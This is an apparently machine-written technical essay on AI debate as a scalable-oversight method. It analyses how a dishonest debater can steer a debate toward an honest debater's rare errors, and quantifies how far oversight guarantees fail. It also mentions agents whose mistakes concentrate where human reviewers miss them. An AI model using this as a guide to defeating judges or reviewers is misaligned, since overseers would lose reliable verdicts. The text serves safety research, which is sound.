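# How a dishonest debater can exploit an honest debater's rare mistakes

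## Debate when the honest side can be wrong

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, who is a human or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict is the reward used to train both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their basic game, both models see a question, state their answers (which may be the same) and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

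Much of the later theory uses a more regular form of the game. One debater, the prover, defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, smaller claims that together settle the larger one. The other debater, the challenger, disputes the claim and picks one subclaim to examine. The prover splits that subclaim, the challenger picks again, and after a fixed number of steps the remaining subclaim is small enough for the judge to decide directly. With q subclaims per step (the width) and d steps (the depth), the full argument has up to q^d end points, and the judge sees one of them. The two sides agree beforehand on an aggregator, a rule that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The simplest is AND, where a claim holds if every subclaim holds.

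Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one debater having a tree of arguments in its head while the other walks down the tree looking for a flawed leaf. A branch is a subclaim with everything beneath it. One walk can be enough because, when subclaims are joined by AND, a false claim must have at least one false subclaim, and the same holds at each level down to a false leaf. A challenger who can follow the false subclaims to that leaf exposes the lie, while a true claim with sound support has no false subclaims to find.

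Two conventions keep the debate short. First, a debater needs to find only one flaw in the opponent's case to win, even if the opponent gave several arguments, whereas human competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Second, a debater who switches to a different argument midway loses. Commitment helped the honest player in a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of games when the liar could change its false label along the way, and 88.9% when the liar had to name it in advance. Both conventions make it harder for liars to win, but they are equally hard on a debater that makes an honest mistake.

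### A true claim that loses

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. The prover writes the code and the challenger reviews it. Their dispute narrows to which version of a library runs in production, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code. A small change to this example puts the honest side at a disadvantage.

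Suppose an honest prover has changed a function that reads dates from customer records, and claims that the change is safe to deploy. The claim is true. The prover supports it with three subclaims:

1. For every record with a valid date, the new function returns the same date as the old one.
2. For a record with an empty date field, the date library raises an error, which the program catches.
3. No other part of the program calls the function.

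Subclaim 2 is false because the version of the library in production returns a blank value instead of an error. This does no harm, since the program discards records with empty date fields before they reach the function. The prover could have cited this but did not think of it.

The challenger picks subclaim 2. The prover splits it into two further claims, that the library's documentation describes the error and that production runs the version the documentation covers. The challenger picks the claim about the version. The judge looks up the version number, finds that the prover is wrong, and awards the debate to the challenger. The judge made no mistake and the challenger said nothing false about the library, but the verdict on the code change is wrong, and training penalizes the prover for a correct answer. The prover would have won if the challenger had picked subclaim 1 or 3.

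Once the challenger has found the error, the prover cannot save itself by bringing up the earlier stage, because that would be switching arguments. In a sample debate about holidays, Irving and colleagues have a debater abandon Alaska for Hawaii after the opponent has proposed Bali. They hold that the debater should lose, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They recognize the pressure this puts on a debater that has made a mistake, and one of their variants uses a separate agent at each step so that a later speaker has no motive to defend an earlier speaker's "unintentional misstatement". The drawback is that the judge must score individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than scoring the whole debate.

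The instructions to the judge can make an honest debater's mistakes more damaging. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the rules that a team at OpenAI arrived at in late 2019 after many debates between people. The judge is to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater loses if compelling evidence shows that it has lied or misled. The rules left open who chooses the point to examine next, and to be conservative the team let the dishonest debater choose. The team defended the assumption of perfect honesty by arguing that how a judge behaves when neither debater is perfectly honest does not change optimal play. That defence is fair for a theory of optimal play, but a trained model that is honest but occasionally makes mistakes does not play optimally. The team also worried that a signal that favours only complete honesty might be hard to learn from.

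### What the theory guarantees, and to whom

Theorists judge a debate protocol by two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover of a true claim wins against every opponent. Soundness means that a false claim loses if the challenger is honest. A prover may beat nearly all the challengers it meets in training and still lack completeness, because a single challenger that can find its weaknesses is enough to defeat it.

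For their own theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an efficient algorithm. They proved that optimal play then settles any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power and the judge is "free of error". Such a debater can evaluate the whole tree before making its first statement, so it answers every question correctly. Irving and colleagues did not expect this of real systems. They hoped that agents close to optimal play would be "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human", but said this hope was far from a solid argument.

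Later work has relaxed the assumption about computing power much more than the assumption about correctness. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras objected that the honest strategy of 2018 had to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and designed protocols in which an honest debater needs far less computation. The honest debater must still report each step of the computation accurately, within a small tolerance. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) returns to defining debate with "two competing all-powerful provers", where the honest one can always force the correct outcome.

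Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that, in their protocol, an honest prover of a true claim is certain to win if it can solve the problem at every node of its argument tree. The proof goes down the tree level by level. Because the prover's answers are correct at each level, they agree with what it claimed one level up and, at the bottom, with the judge, so no losing condition arises. If the prover gets even one node wrong, the proof no longer guarantees a win against a challenger who steers the debate towards that node.

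Brown-Cohen and colleagues' completeness theorem allows the prover's knowledge to fail on a small fraction of top-level questions. On all the others, a single strategy must answer every query in the decomposition correctly. The allowance helps little when an honest model's mistakes are scattered thinly across many decomposition trees, because the model can then violate this condition on most questions while answering almost every individual query correctly.

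When the honest prover can make mistakes, the completeness guarantee fails. Soundness still holds because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the prover. An honest challenger's mistakes threaten soundness instead, at least where the challenger has to recognise the false subclaim. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 result needs a challenger who can do this.

Researchers don't expect training to remove all of an honest debater's mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. One of its four key claims is that near the equilibrium of the debate game, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Another is that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

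### Three kinds of honest error

Different mistakes by an honest debater can give the opponent very different opportunities. An honest prover can give the wrong answer to a subclaim, or it can support a true conclusion with a flawed step, as in the code example. An honest challenger can miss a flaw or object to a correct step.

The effect of a wrong answer to a subclaim depends on the aggregator. Suppose the prover has properly split a true claim under AND, so that all the subclaims are true. Any wrong answer must then be "false", which makes AND return "false" for the whole claim and contradicts the prover's position. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a prover whose answers do not yield its own claim loses immediately, before the challenger makes any choice. The challenger's skill therefore makes no difference, and no rule for choosing branches can help the prover. However, the prover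 could catch the contradiction by comparing its answers with its claim before submitting them.

A majority vote keeps a single mistaken answer from contradicting a true claim, but the prover can still lose the debate because of that mistake. Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers in a field are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover counts 66 in favour, but one of the 66 is unsound. The true count is 65, far above the 50 that a majority requires, so the claim is true and the prover's answers are consistent with it. But a challenger who picks the unsound paper makes the prover defend a falsehood. If the judge decides the paper directly, the prover loses immediately. If the debate goes deeper, the prover can't recover by answering correctly, because correct answers would contradict the wrong answer it has already given.

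A flawed step passes the consistency check even under AND, because the prover believes the step and answers "true", and all the answers are consistent with the claim. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports a real case from their experiments with physics puzzles. One honest argument about melting icebergs defended the right answer, but the note beside it reads "Honest would probably lose if node 9 is judged". The argument already had more than 20 nodes, although only one branch had reached a leaf. Whoever built the tree had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available as support, and would have had to go back and restructure that part around all the forces on the iceberg.

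The formal model of Li and colleagues excludes flawed steps by definition. It allows a split only if correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the claim, and a prover who proposes any other split loses immediately. This assumes that a human can easily tell a good split from a bad one. In the code example, the three subclaims would have established that the change was safe if all three had been true. The split looked sound, and the judge would have had to know already that subclaim 2 was false to reject it.

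A dishonest prover can write claims that lead an honest challenger to make a losing choice. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a prover who falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The prover supports this by claiming that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and four between 11 and 20, which is correct. If the challenger picks the second range instead of the first, where the false count is, it has lost, because the prover only has to tell the truth from then on.

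In doubly-efficient debate, a challenger can lose a debate it should have won by objecting too early to a correct step or by letting a false step pass. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol. The prover lays out a computation step by step, and the challenger may stop it once to dispute the current step. The judge checks only that step, and the prover wins if it is correct. The prover also wins if the computation ends without an objection.

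A challenger can also miss a flaw because it is too hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose conclusion both sides know to be wrong, even though neither can identify the faulty step. The outcome is the same as after a slip, but a more careful challenger of the same ability would do no better.

Whether the honest debater acts as prover or challenger, its opponent helps choose the questions it faces. A dishonest challenger picks the branch, and a dishonest prover writes the subclaims that the challenger must judge. The honest debater's error rate ε is the share of questions it gets wrong under a stated distribution of questions. The questions it faces during a debate follow a different distribution, the query distribution, and the following sections use "steering" to mean the opponent's influence on that distribution. How small errors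 add up over many questions is partly a matter of arithmetic. We also need to know how an opponent steers a debate to the few questions that the honest debater gets wrong, and which query distributions keep the debate away from them.

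## Why a low average error rate does not prevent frequent losses

Suppose an evaluator draws questions at random and finds that an honest debater gets one in a thousand wrong. This measures the debater's error rate on questions drawn that way. If someone else chooses the questions, the same debater may get anywhere from none to all of them wrong.

### An error rate needs a distribution

Let E be the set of questions that the honest debater gets wrong, and let μ be a distribution that gives each question a probability. The error rate is the total probability of the questions in E:

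ε = μ(E)

The questions in a debate follow the query distribution ν, so the honest debater errs at the rate ν(E). A small ε alone does not limit this rate. If ν produces only questions from E, then ν(E) is 1, however small ε is.

Suppose a debater can add any two numbers from 0 to 999 correctly, except when the first number is 617. If both numbers are drawn at random, its error rate is 0.001. But an opponent who always puts 617 first will make the debater answer wrongly every time. A teacher whose exercises never use 617 will not find any errors to correct.

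Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, raises this problem for the human judge. He asks which distribution of questions we mean when we assume that humans are wrong on at most a fraction ε of them. It could be a natural one, such as the questions people normally receive, or the one that arises at the end points of debates between trained debaters. He warns that debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of which fall within one small fraction of the natural distribution. If humans are wrong on that fraction, their accuracy on other questions does not help. The same reasoning applies to an honest debater, since it relies only on the errors forming a set of low probability.

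Irving points out that developers always know the distribution of questions that debates produce, because they can observe it in the trained debaters' behaviour. They may not know the natural distribution. They could therefore test the honest debater on questions sampled from debates, if they had correct answers to compare with. But the result would hold only for the opponent in those debates. Completeness requires the honest debater to beat every opponent, and a new opponent produces a new distribution of questions.

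A small fraction of all questions can include every question that matters to one debate. Irving models errors in unknown places by letting one debater overwrite the answers to any set of questions whose total probability is at most ε. A reader of his post applied this rule to a simpler problem, in which the debaters dispute whether a particular program ever halts and an oracle answers such questions about any program. Under a uniform distribution, the programs relevant to the disputed one are a tiny fraction of the total, so a debater who picks the set after seeing the question can overwrite every useful answer. Similarly, a model with an error rate of 0.001 over all medical questions could be wrong about every question on one rare disease.

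### One prover, three challengers

An opponent's choices can make errors far more damaging, even when the errors are spread evenly across subjects. For example, suppose an honest prover with an error rate of 0.001 defends a true claim in a debate of width 10 and depth 4. In each round, the prover writes and answers ten subclaims, and the challenger picks one. The full tree below the main claim has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 subclaims.

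The calculation rests on three assumptions:

1. Each of the prover's answers is wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others.
2. A wrong answer does not contradict the prover's claim when the prover gives it, so the debate continues. This is typical of a majority vote with a wide margin.
3. The prover loses exactly when the challenger's path passes through a wrong answer.

The third assumption fits the consistency check of Li and colleagues, under which correct answers further down would contradict the earlier mistake. If N answers can decide the debate, the chance that at least one is wrong is

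1 − (1 − ε)^N

A challenger who picks at random follows one path through the tree, so only the four answers on that path matter, and the prover loses 0.4% of debates.

A more observant challenger recognises a wrong answer as soon as the prover gives it. In each round, it picks a wrong answer if any of the ten is wrong. Otherwise, it picks any answer and sees ten new ones in the next round. Over four rounds it can check up to 40 answers, and the prover loses 3.9% of debates.

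Now suppose the challenger can also foresee errors in branches that the prover has not yet opened. If any of the tree's 11,110 answers is wrong, the challenger picks the branch that leads to it. The tree contains about 11 wrong answers on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1.5 in 100,000, so the prover loses more than 99.99% of debates.

A challenger with only partial foresight can still cause many of the losses. If it can see one round ahead, it checks 110 answers before its first choice and 100 new ones before each of the next two. It has already seen the final ten answers by its last choice, so the total is 310.

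| Challenger | Answers that matter | Chance that the prover loses |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 4 | 0.4% |
| Recognises errors in the current round | 40 | 3.9% |
| Also foresees errors one round ahead | 310 | 26.7% |
| Also foresees errors two rounds ahead | 2,110 | 87.9% |
| Foresees errors in the whole tree | 11,110 | over 99.99% |

The prover is equally accurate in every row. It could get one question in 400 wrong and still hold the random challenger to a 1% chance of winning. Holding a challenger with full foresight to the same 1% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 1.1 million.

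Before its first choice, a challenger with full foresight must know every subclaim the prover would write beneath each branch, down to the bottom, and which of them the prover would get wrong. This is possible only if the prover's mistakes are fixed. If chance decides whether the prover slips at the moment it answers, even a challenger with a perfect copy of the prover cannot know in advance where the slips will be, and it can do no better than the observant challenger. The independence in the first assumption is compatible with fixed mistakes. It means that an error on one question is no evidence about the next, but the prover can still repeat the same mistake every time it meets the same question. The next section covers how a challenger might learn where the mistakes are.

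In some protocols, the challenger can exploit the prover's mistakes without predicting where they will occur. One example is doubly-efficient debate, as restated by Holland and colleagues, where the challenger may dispute any step as the prover writes it. Suppose there are 10,000 steps and the prover has a 0.001 probability of making an error larger than the judge tolerates on each one. A challenger who can only recognise a bad step when it appears will still see at least one in 99.995% of debates. In the branching debate, the same challenger never sees most of the prover's mistakes, because they lie in branches that nobody opens.

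### When errors cluster

If the prover's errors are not independent, the random and observant challengers may win much less often than these figures suggest, but hardly more often. The chance that at least one of N answers is wrong is at most Nε, however the errors are related. This limits the random challenger, with four answers, to winning 0.4% of debates, and the observant challenger, with 40, to 4%, provided that it picks at random when it sees no error. Suppose the prover gets every answer wrong in one tree out of a thousand and makes no mistakes in the others. Its error rate is still 0.001, but all three challengers win only 0.1% of debates, including the one with full foresight, which won nearly all of them when errors were independent. A real model's mistakes presumably cluster to some degree, by subject or question type, so its losses would fall somewhere between these two cases.

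Clustering also determines whether the completeness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues applies, because the theorem requires that only a minority of trees contain mistakes. With the extreme clustering just described, 0.1% of trees contain a mistake. With independent errors in trees of 11,110 subclaims, more than 99.99% do, and the theorem gives no guarantee. A developer can't tell from ε alone which case holds. A more useful test would count the trees that the prover answers without any mistakes.

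### Limiting how far the opponent can shift the questions

Independence is unnecessary for a general bound on the honest debater's error rate under steering. What the bound needs is a limit on how much more likely the opponent can make any question. Suppose that, for every question x,

ν(x) ≤ K μ(x)

where K is a fixed number. K is a bound on the density ratio, the probability of a question during the debate divided by its probability under the reference distribution. Adding up over the questions in E gives

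ν(E) = Σ ν(x) ≤ K Σ μ(x) = K μ(E) = Kε

where both sums run over the questions in E. The honest debater's error rate on the questions it actually faces is therefore at most Kε. For an error rate of 0.001 and K = 20, this is 2%.

The proof doesn't depend on what the opponent knows, so the bound holds even against an opponent with a complete list of the honest debater's mistakes. Such an opponent can reach the bound by making every question in E exactly K times as likely and lowering the probability of the others to compensate, which is possible as long as Kε is at most 1. Once K reaches 1/ε, the bound gives no protection.

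The bound also covers a debater whose answer to the same question varies. The sum is the same, except that each question has a chance of error instead of always being answered correctly or always incorrectly. If every question has the same chance of error, an opponent who chooses questions before hearing the answers gains nothing by changing their distribution.

In a branching debate, the natural reference distribution is a random path that takes each of the q branches with probability 1/q in every round. After d rounds, this path reaches any particular end point with probability 1/q^d. An opponent who chooses the branches freely can reach that end point with certainty, which makes it q^d times as likely, so K = q^d.

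In the worked example, K is 10 for questions in the first round, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in the next three. The bound on the error rate is 1% in the first round, 10% in the second and 100% by the third, at which point a perfectly informed challenger may be able to reach an error every time.

The observant challenger has the same freedom under the rules but doesn't know enough to use it fully. It learns nothing from the correct answers in one round about the errors beneath them. In each round it can only pick one of ten fresh answers, so, averaged over many debates, it makes no question more than ten times as likely as on a random path. Adding the bounds for four rounds gives 4 × 10 × 0.001, or 4%, just above the exact figure of 3.9%. The rules limit how large K can be, and how close an opponent can get to that limit depends on what it knows.

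Changing the shape of the tree does not lower the ceiling if the number of end points stays the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a computation of T steps splits naturally by repeated halving, down to single steps. The width is then 2 and the depth is log₂ T, so K = 2^(log₂ T) = T. In doubly-efficient debate, the challenger may dispute any one of the T steps directly, so K is also T. The two debates differ in how much the challenger can see before it chooses.

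### Smoothed adversaries in online learning

Researchers in online learning study opponents who face the same kind of limit. In this setting, a learner predicts the labels of examples that arrive one at a time and sees each correct label afterwards. Theorists used to study two extremes, in which the examples were either drawn at random from one distribution or chosen freely by an adversary. Smoothed analysis lies between them. It was first used to explain why some algorithms, such as the simplex method for optimisation problems, run fast in practice even though rare inputs can make them extremely slow.

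In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021), the adversary chooses a distribution in each round, and the example is drawn from it. The distribution is σ-smooth if no set of examples has more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. This is the density-ratio condition with K = 1/σ. The uniform distribution is only a convenient reference, and *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that its results for smoothed adversaries extend to any known base distribution.

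Like a challenger in a debate, the adversary in this model can adapt, choosing its next distribution after seeing the earlier examples and the learner's responses. If the set of errors is fixed, adapting does not let the adversary exceed the bound, because the expected number of errors in each round is at most Kε whatever happened before. Haghtalab and colleagues use this fact in their own proof to bound the expected total over n rounds by nKε.

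They also show that such an adversary can do little more than pick from a modest number of random examples. Suppose the adversary draws uniformly from a set S that contains a fraction σ of all examples. We can get the same distribution by drawing k examples uniformly from the whole domain and picking at random from those that fall in S. This fails only if all k examples miss S, which has probability (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.1 and k = 50, it succeeds 99.5% of the time. The argument extends to every σ-smooth distribution on a finite domain, because each is a mixture of uniform distributions on sets at least as large as S.

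This explains why counting the answers that matter and bounding the density ratio give similar results. A challenger who picks one of ten random answers makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single random draw. Conversely, a challenger choosing from a few dozen random answers can nearly always do what a smoothed adversary with K = 10 does.

The learning guarantees are more encouraging than anything available to an honest debater. The learner's excess errors, meaning those beyond what the best fixed rule in hindsight would make, depend on K only through its logarithm. To prove this, Haghtalab and colleagues replace a large class of rules with a finite list of stand-ins. If a stand-in disagrees with its rule on a fraction ε of uniformly drawn examples, an adversary can raise this to Kε. They therefore use a finer list as K grows, which makes ε smaller. A finer list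 is longer, but the learner's excess errors grow only with the logarithm of its length. A developer has no comparable way to refine a trained debater. A tenfold increase in K cancels the benefit of a tenfold reduction in the debater's ε.

### How much of the question the opponent controls

There are three levels of steering: the opponent may choose among branches that the honest debater wrote, write the subclaims that the honest debater must answer, or choose the opening question. The rules determine the value of K only when the opponent chooses among branches.

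When a dishonest challenger chooses among the honest prover's branches, K is at most q^d. A developer can calculate this bound before training and compare it with the prover's error rate on random paths. The honest prover also controls what it writes, so if it can identify a subject on which it is unreliable, it may be able to support its claim another way. A later section examines drawing the branch at random, which would reduce K to 1.

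A dishonest prover has much more freedom because it writes the subclaims itself. If a subclaim has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference distribution, the prover can still present it in every debate, which requires K to be at least a trillion. If the reference distribution never produces the subclaim, no finite K satisfies the condition. An honest challenger must then find the false subclaim among questions it may never have been tested on. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest estimator must assign probabilities to such subclaims.

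Their example of prime numbers shows how easily a prover can leave the reference distribution. Both debaters can quickly test whether a large number is prime. Suppose a developer has measured the honest debater's error rate on such questions and found it close to zero. The dishonest prover then claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. To support this, it divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. The honest challenger knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but to find a false one it would have to factor the number, which no known method can do efficiently. The developer measured only how often the honest debater misjudges whether a number is prime, so the low error rate doesn't show that it can find the false subclaim.

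A prover can reach such questions without planning to, since training rewards it for whatever its opponent misses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that a similar effect occurs in safety research done by AI agents, where optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer who finds 999 out of 1,000 randomly planted errors may therefore miss a large share of the errors in work that agents have optimised to pass review.

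*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) shows that any class of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity, can be learned under a weaker condition than a bounded density ratio. Sets of questions with very small probability under the reference distribution must also have small probability under every distribution the adversary may choose, and the second probability must shrink to zero along with the first. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, prove that some condition of this kind is also necessary if all such classes are to be learnable.

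Without such a limit, an adversary has infinitely many non-overlapping sets of questions, each of which it can hit with at least some fixed probability. In their proof, Blanchard and colleagues arrange these sets in order and label them with a rule that has a single hidden cut-off. The adversary keeps asking about sets in the range where the cut-off may still lie, as in a binary search, so the learner keeps making errors at a constant rate. A prover who writes its own subclaims has similar freedom, since it can always move to another narrow subject. The theorem shows that good performance under the reference distribution does not guarantee good performance against an opponent with this much freedom. It does not prove that a particular honest debater will fail on those subjects, because it concerns learners that face the least favourable rule in a class.

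If the opponent controls the opening question, K is just as unlimited and the opponent has even less work to do. When it picks a question from E, the honest debater commits itself to a wrong answer before the first subclaim, and the opponent can win by arguing for the truth. In the formal game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, neither debater chooses the opening question. The game draws it from μ, and the soundness guarantee is an average over that draw. The guarantee therefore holds whatever subclaims a dishonest prover writes, but it does not cover a question that an opponent has selected. Li and colleagues instead prove a worst-case result, which holds for each opening question separately and needs no reference distribution. Their result requires the honest prover to be able to solve every node of its tree, so no question in the tree can belong to E.

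A developer can also control who asks the questions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the company's own developers ask them, and the questions must concern AI research and may not involve value judgements. The developers log and monitor conversations with one copy of the system to enforce these limits. They also continue training during deployment to limit the effect of changes in the questions. These measures restrict the opening questions but don't give a value for K. The sketch accepts the remaining errors because, in the setting it describes, a few mistakes can do only a little damage. That reasoning suits an error rate averaged over many separate tasks, but a single mistake on the path the opponent chooses can decide the verdict of a debate.

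## What an opponent must know to find the mistakes

To exploit a mistake, an opponent must come across a question that the honest debater gets wrong and notice that the answer is wrong. If the honest debater's error rate is ε, an opponent who draws questions at random from the reference distribution needs 1/ε questions on average to come across a mistake, or 1,000 when ε is 0.001. It needs about 3/ε for a 95% chance of coming across at least one.

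In the worked example with 11,110 subclaims, an opponent with a private copy of the prover could use it to write out the tree before the debate. If the prover makes the same mistakes every time, the opponent should encounter one within the first thousand or so answers. Generating that many answers takes very little compute by the standards of AI training.

Noticing the mistake can be much harder. Suppose the opponent flags 90% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. In the full tree, it flags about 10 real mistakes and 111 correct answers. If it steers the debate to a flagged answer at random, it reaches a real mistake about one time in twelve. Most of its flags will be false until its false-alarm rate falls below ε. A second check with the same accuracy would leave nine real mistakes and about one correct answer, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's.

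An opponent in training can also learn from the judge's verdicts. Even the challenger who picks branches at random wins about one debate in 250, and each win shows that the prover erred somewhere on that path. This helps in later debates if the same questions return and the prover repeats its mistakes, or if the mistakes cluster in subjects that the opponent can learn to recognise. Researchers trained opponents against Go programs in this way, as the next section describes.

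### A copy can share the honest debater's blind spots

Both debaters are often copies of the same model, so the dishonest debater can predict which subclaims the honest one will write and how it will answer them. This kind of foresight badly hurt the honest debater in the worked example. But if the dishonest debater believes the same wrong answers, it won't recognize them as mistakes it could attack.

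Experiments with small models suggest that this happens often. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images. When the models then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation, they accepted an average of 71% of the wrong ones. To separate general leniency from a shared blind spot, the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it.

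Solving the problem again did not help much. When a model answered the question afresh without access to its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A narrower check worked better, in which the model identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then examined that detail without being told which answer was which. This caught 24% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. An opponent who breaks a claim into small factual checks might therefore find errors that the same model misses when it judges the answer as a whole.

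A copy can see some mistakes more easily than the model that made them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the same error when it appears to come from someone else. Many models correct it only in the second case. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that such failures occur at an average rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduces this rate by 89.3%. In these cases, the model knows enough to correct the error but does not apply that knowledge. An opposing copy reads the honest debater's error as someone else's statement, so it is well placed to catch it. A copy is therefore likely to be better at exploiting slips than misconceptions.

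Even a copy with severe blind spots can be dangerous in a large tree. Suppose it recognises only one in ten of the prover's mistakes but raises no false alarms. The recognisable mistakes then occur at a rate of 0.0001, and the chance that the tree contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^11,110 ≈ 67%

With full foresight, the copy still wins two debates out of three.

An opponent built from a different model might find more mistakes, but the errors of different models also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate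 models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

Models' errors also overlap outside general-knowledge tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For almost any given mistake, a group of opponents may therefore include one that sees it, but the group still has to work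 out which member to trust.

An opponent that learns by trial and error can exploit the honest debater's mistakes even if it shares the same blind spots. It only has to learn that it wins by challenging a certain kind of answer, whether or not it can explain why the answer is wrong.

### When the opponent has the algorithm's code

For one important class of problems, complexity theory rules out, in general, the possibility that an honest debater's mistakes are too obscure for any opponent with realistic computing power to find. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and every other problem in NP can be translated into SAT. Most researchers believe that no efficient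 algorithm solves SAT on every formula, which is equivalent to the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for SAT makes mistakes that another efficient algorithm can find. For any deterministic polynomial-time algorithm A, an efficient procedure can generate formulas on which A errs at least one time in six, for infinitely many formula lengths. They proved a similar result for randomised algorithms, with an error rate of more than 3%, assuming instead that NP ≠ RP.

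The proof uses the algorithm A to find A's own mistakes. It first turns A into an algorithm S that searches for values that satisfy the formula. S runs A on the formula to test whether it is satisfiable. If A returns "yes", S sets the first variable to false and then to true, and runs A on each resulting formula. A satisfiable formula must remain satisfiable under at least one of these settings, so if A returns "no" for both, at least one of its three answers is wrong. Otherwise, S keeps a setting for which A returned "yes" and moves on to the next variable. Once every variable is set, S checks directly whether the values satisfy the formula, so it never wrongly reports that a formula is satisfiable. This resembles the consistency check in the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, applied to a claim that holds if either of its two subclaims holds.

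The next step is to write down the statement φₙ: "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S fails to find satisfying values." To prove φₙ, it is enough to present such a formula with its satisfying values, since anyone can check the values and run S on the formula. φₙ is therefore an NP statement, and a standard translation turns it into a SAT formula that describes the workings of A. If S fails on some satisfiable formula of length n, then φₙ is true. Running S on φₙ has three possible outcomes:

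1. A contradicts itself, which yields at most three formulas, with A wrong on at least one.
2. A answers "no", so it is wrong about φₙ.
3. S finds satisfying values for φₙ. These contain a satisfiable formula x on which S fails. Running S on x must then produce either a contradiction or a wrong "no" from A.

Each outcome gives at most three formulas, and A gets at least one of them wrong. If P ≠ NP, S must fail at infinitely many lengths, so the procedure succeeds infinitely often.

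The theorem is a reason not to rely on obscurity, but it does not provide a practical attack on an honest debater. The search takes more time than running A. If A runs in time nᵃ, the bound on the search time grows roughly as n to the power of a constant times a². Gutfreund and colleagues regard the need for extra time as fundamental, because the procedure that generates the formulas must be able to simulate A. If two debaters have equal computing power, neither has the extra time this search needs.

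The opponent also needs A's description. *Non-uniform Hardness for NP via Black-Box Adversaries* (Atserias, 2005) removed this requirement in a related setting. If small circuits cannot solve SAT, then for any given small circuit, an efficient randomised procedure can find a formula on which the circuit errs, just by querying it.

The procedure does not show which of its three formulas A gets wrong, so recognizing the mistake remains a problem. Gutfreund and colleagues discuss a stronger procedure, a "dream-breaker", that would output a satisfiable formula that A gets wrong, along with values that prove it satisfiable. Such procedures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. When the paper appeared, it was an open problem whether the worst-case hardness of NP is enough to guarantee that they exist. In a debate, an opponent without such a proof may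 challenge a correct answer.

The opponent must also be able to ask the question that the honest debater would get wrong. A dishonest challenger usually cannot, because an honest prover's argument about a date-reading function will not contain a formula describing the prover's own computation. A dishonest prover could write such a formula into a subclaim, but the theorem guarantees mistakes only because A attempts every SAT formula. A model that answers questions in a narrower field might make no mistakes in that field.

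### Questions that are hard for every model of a given size

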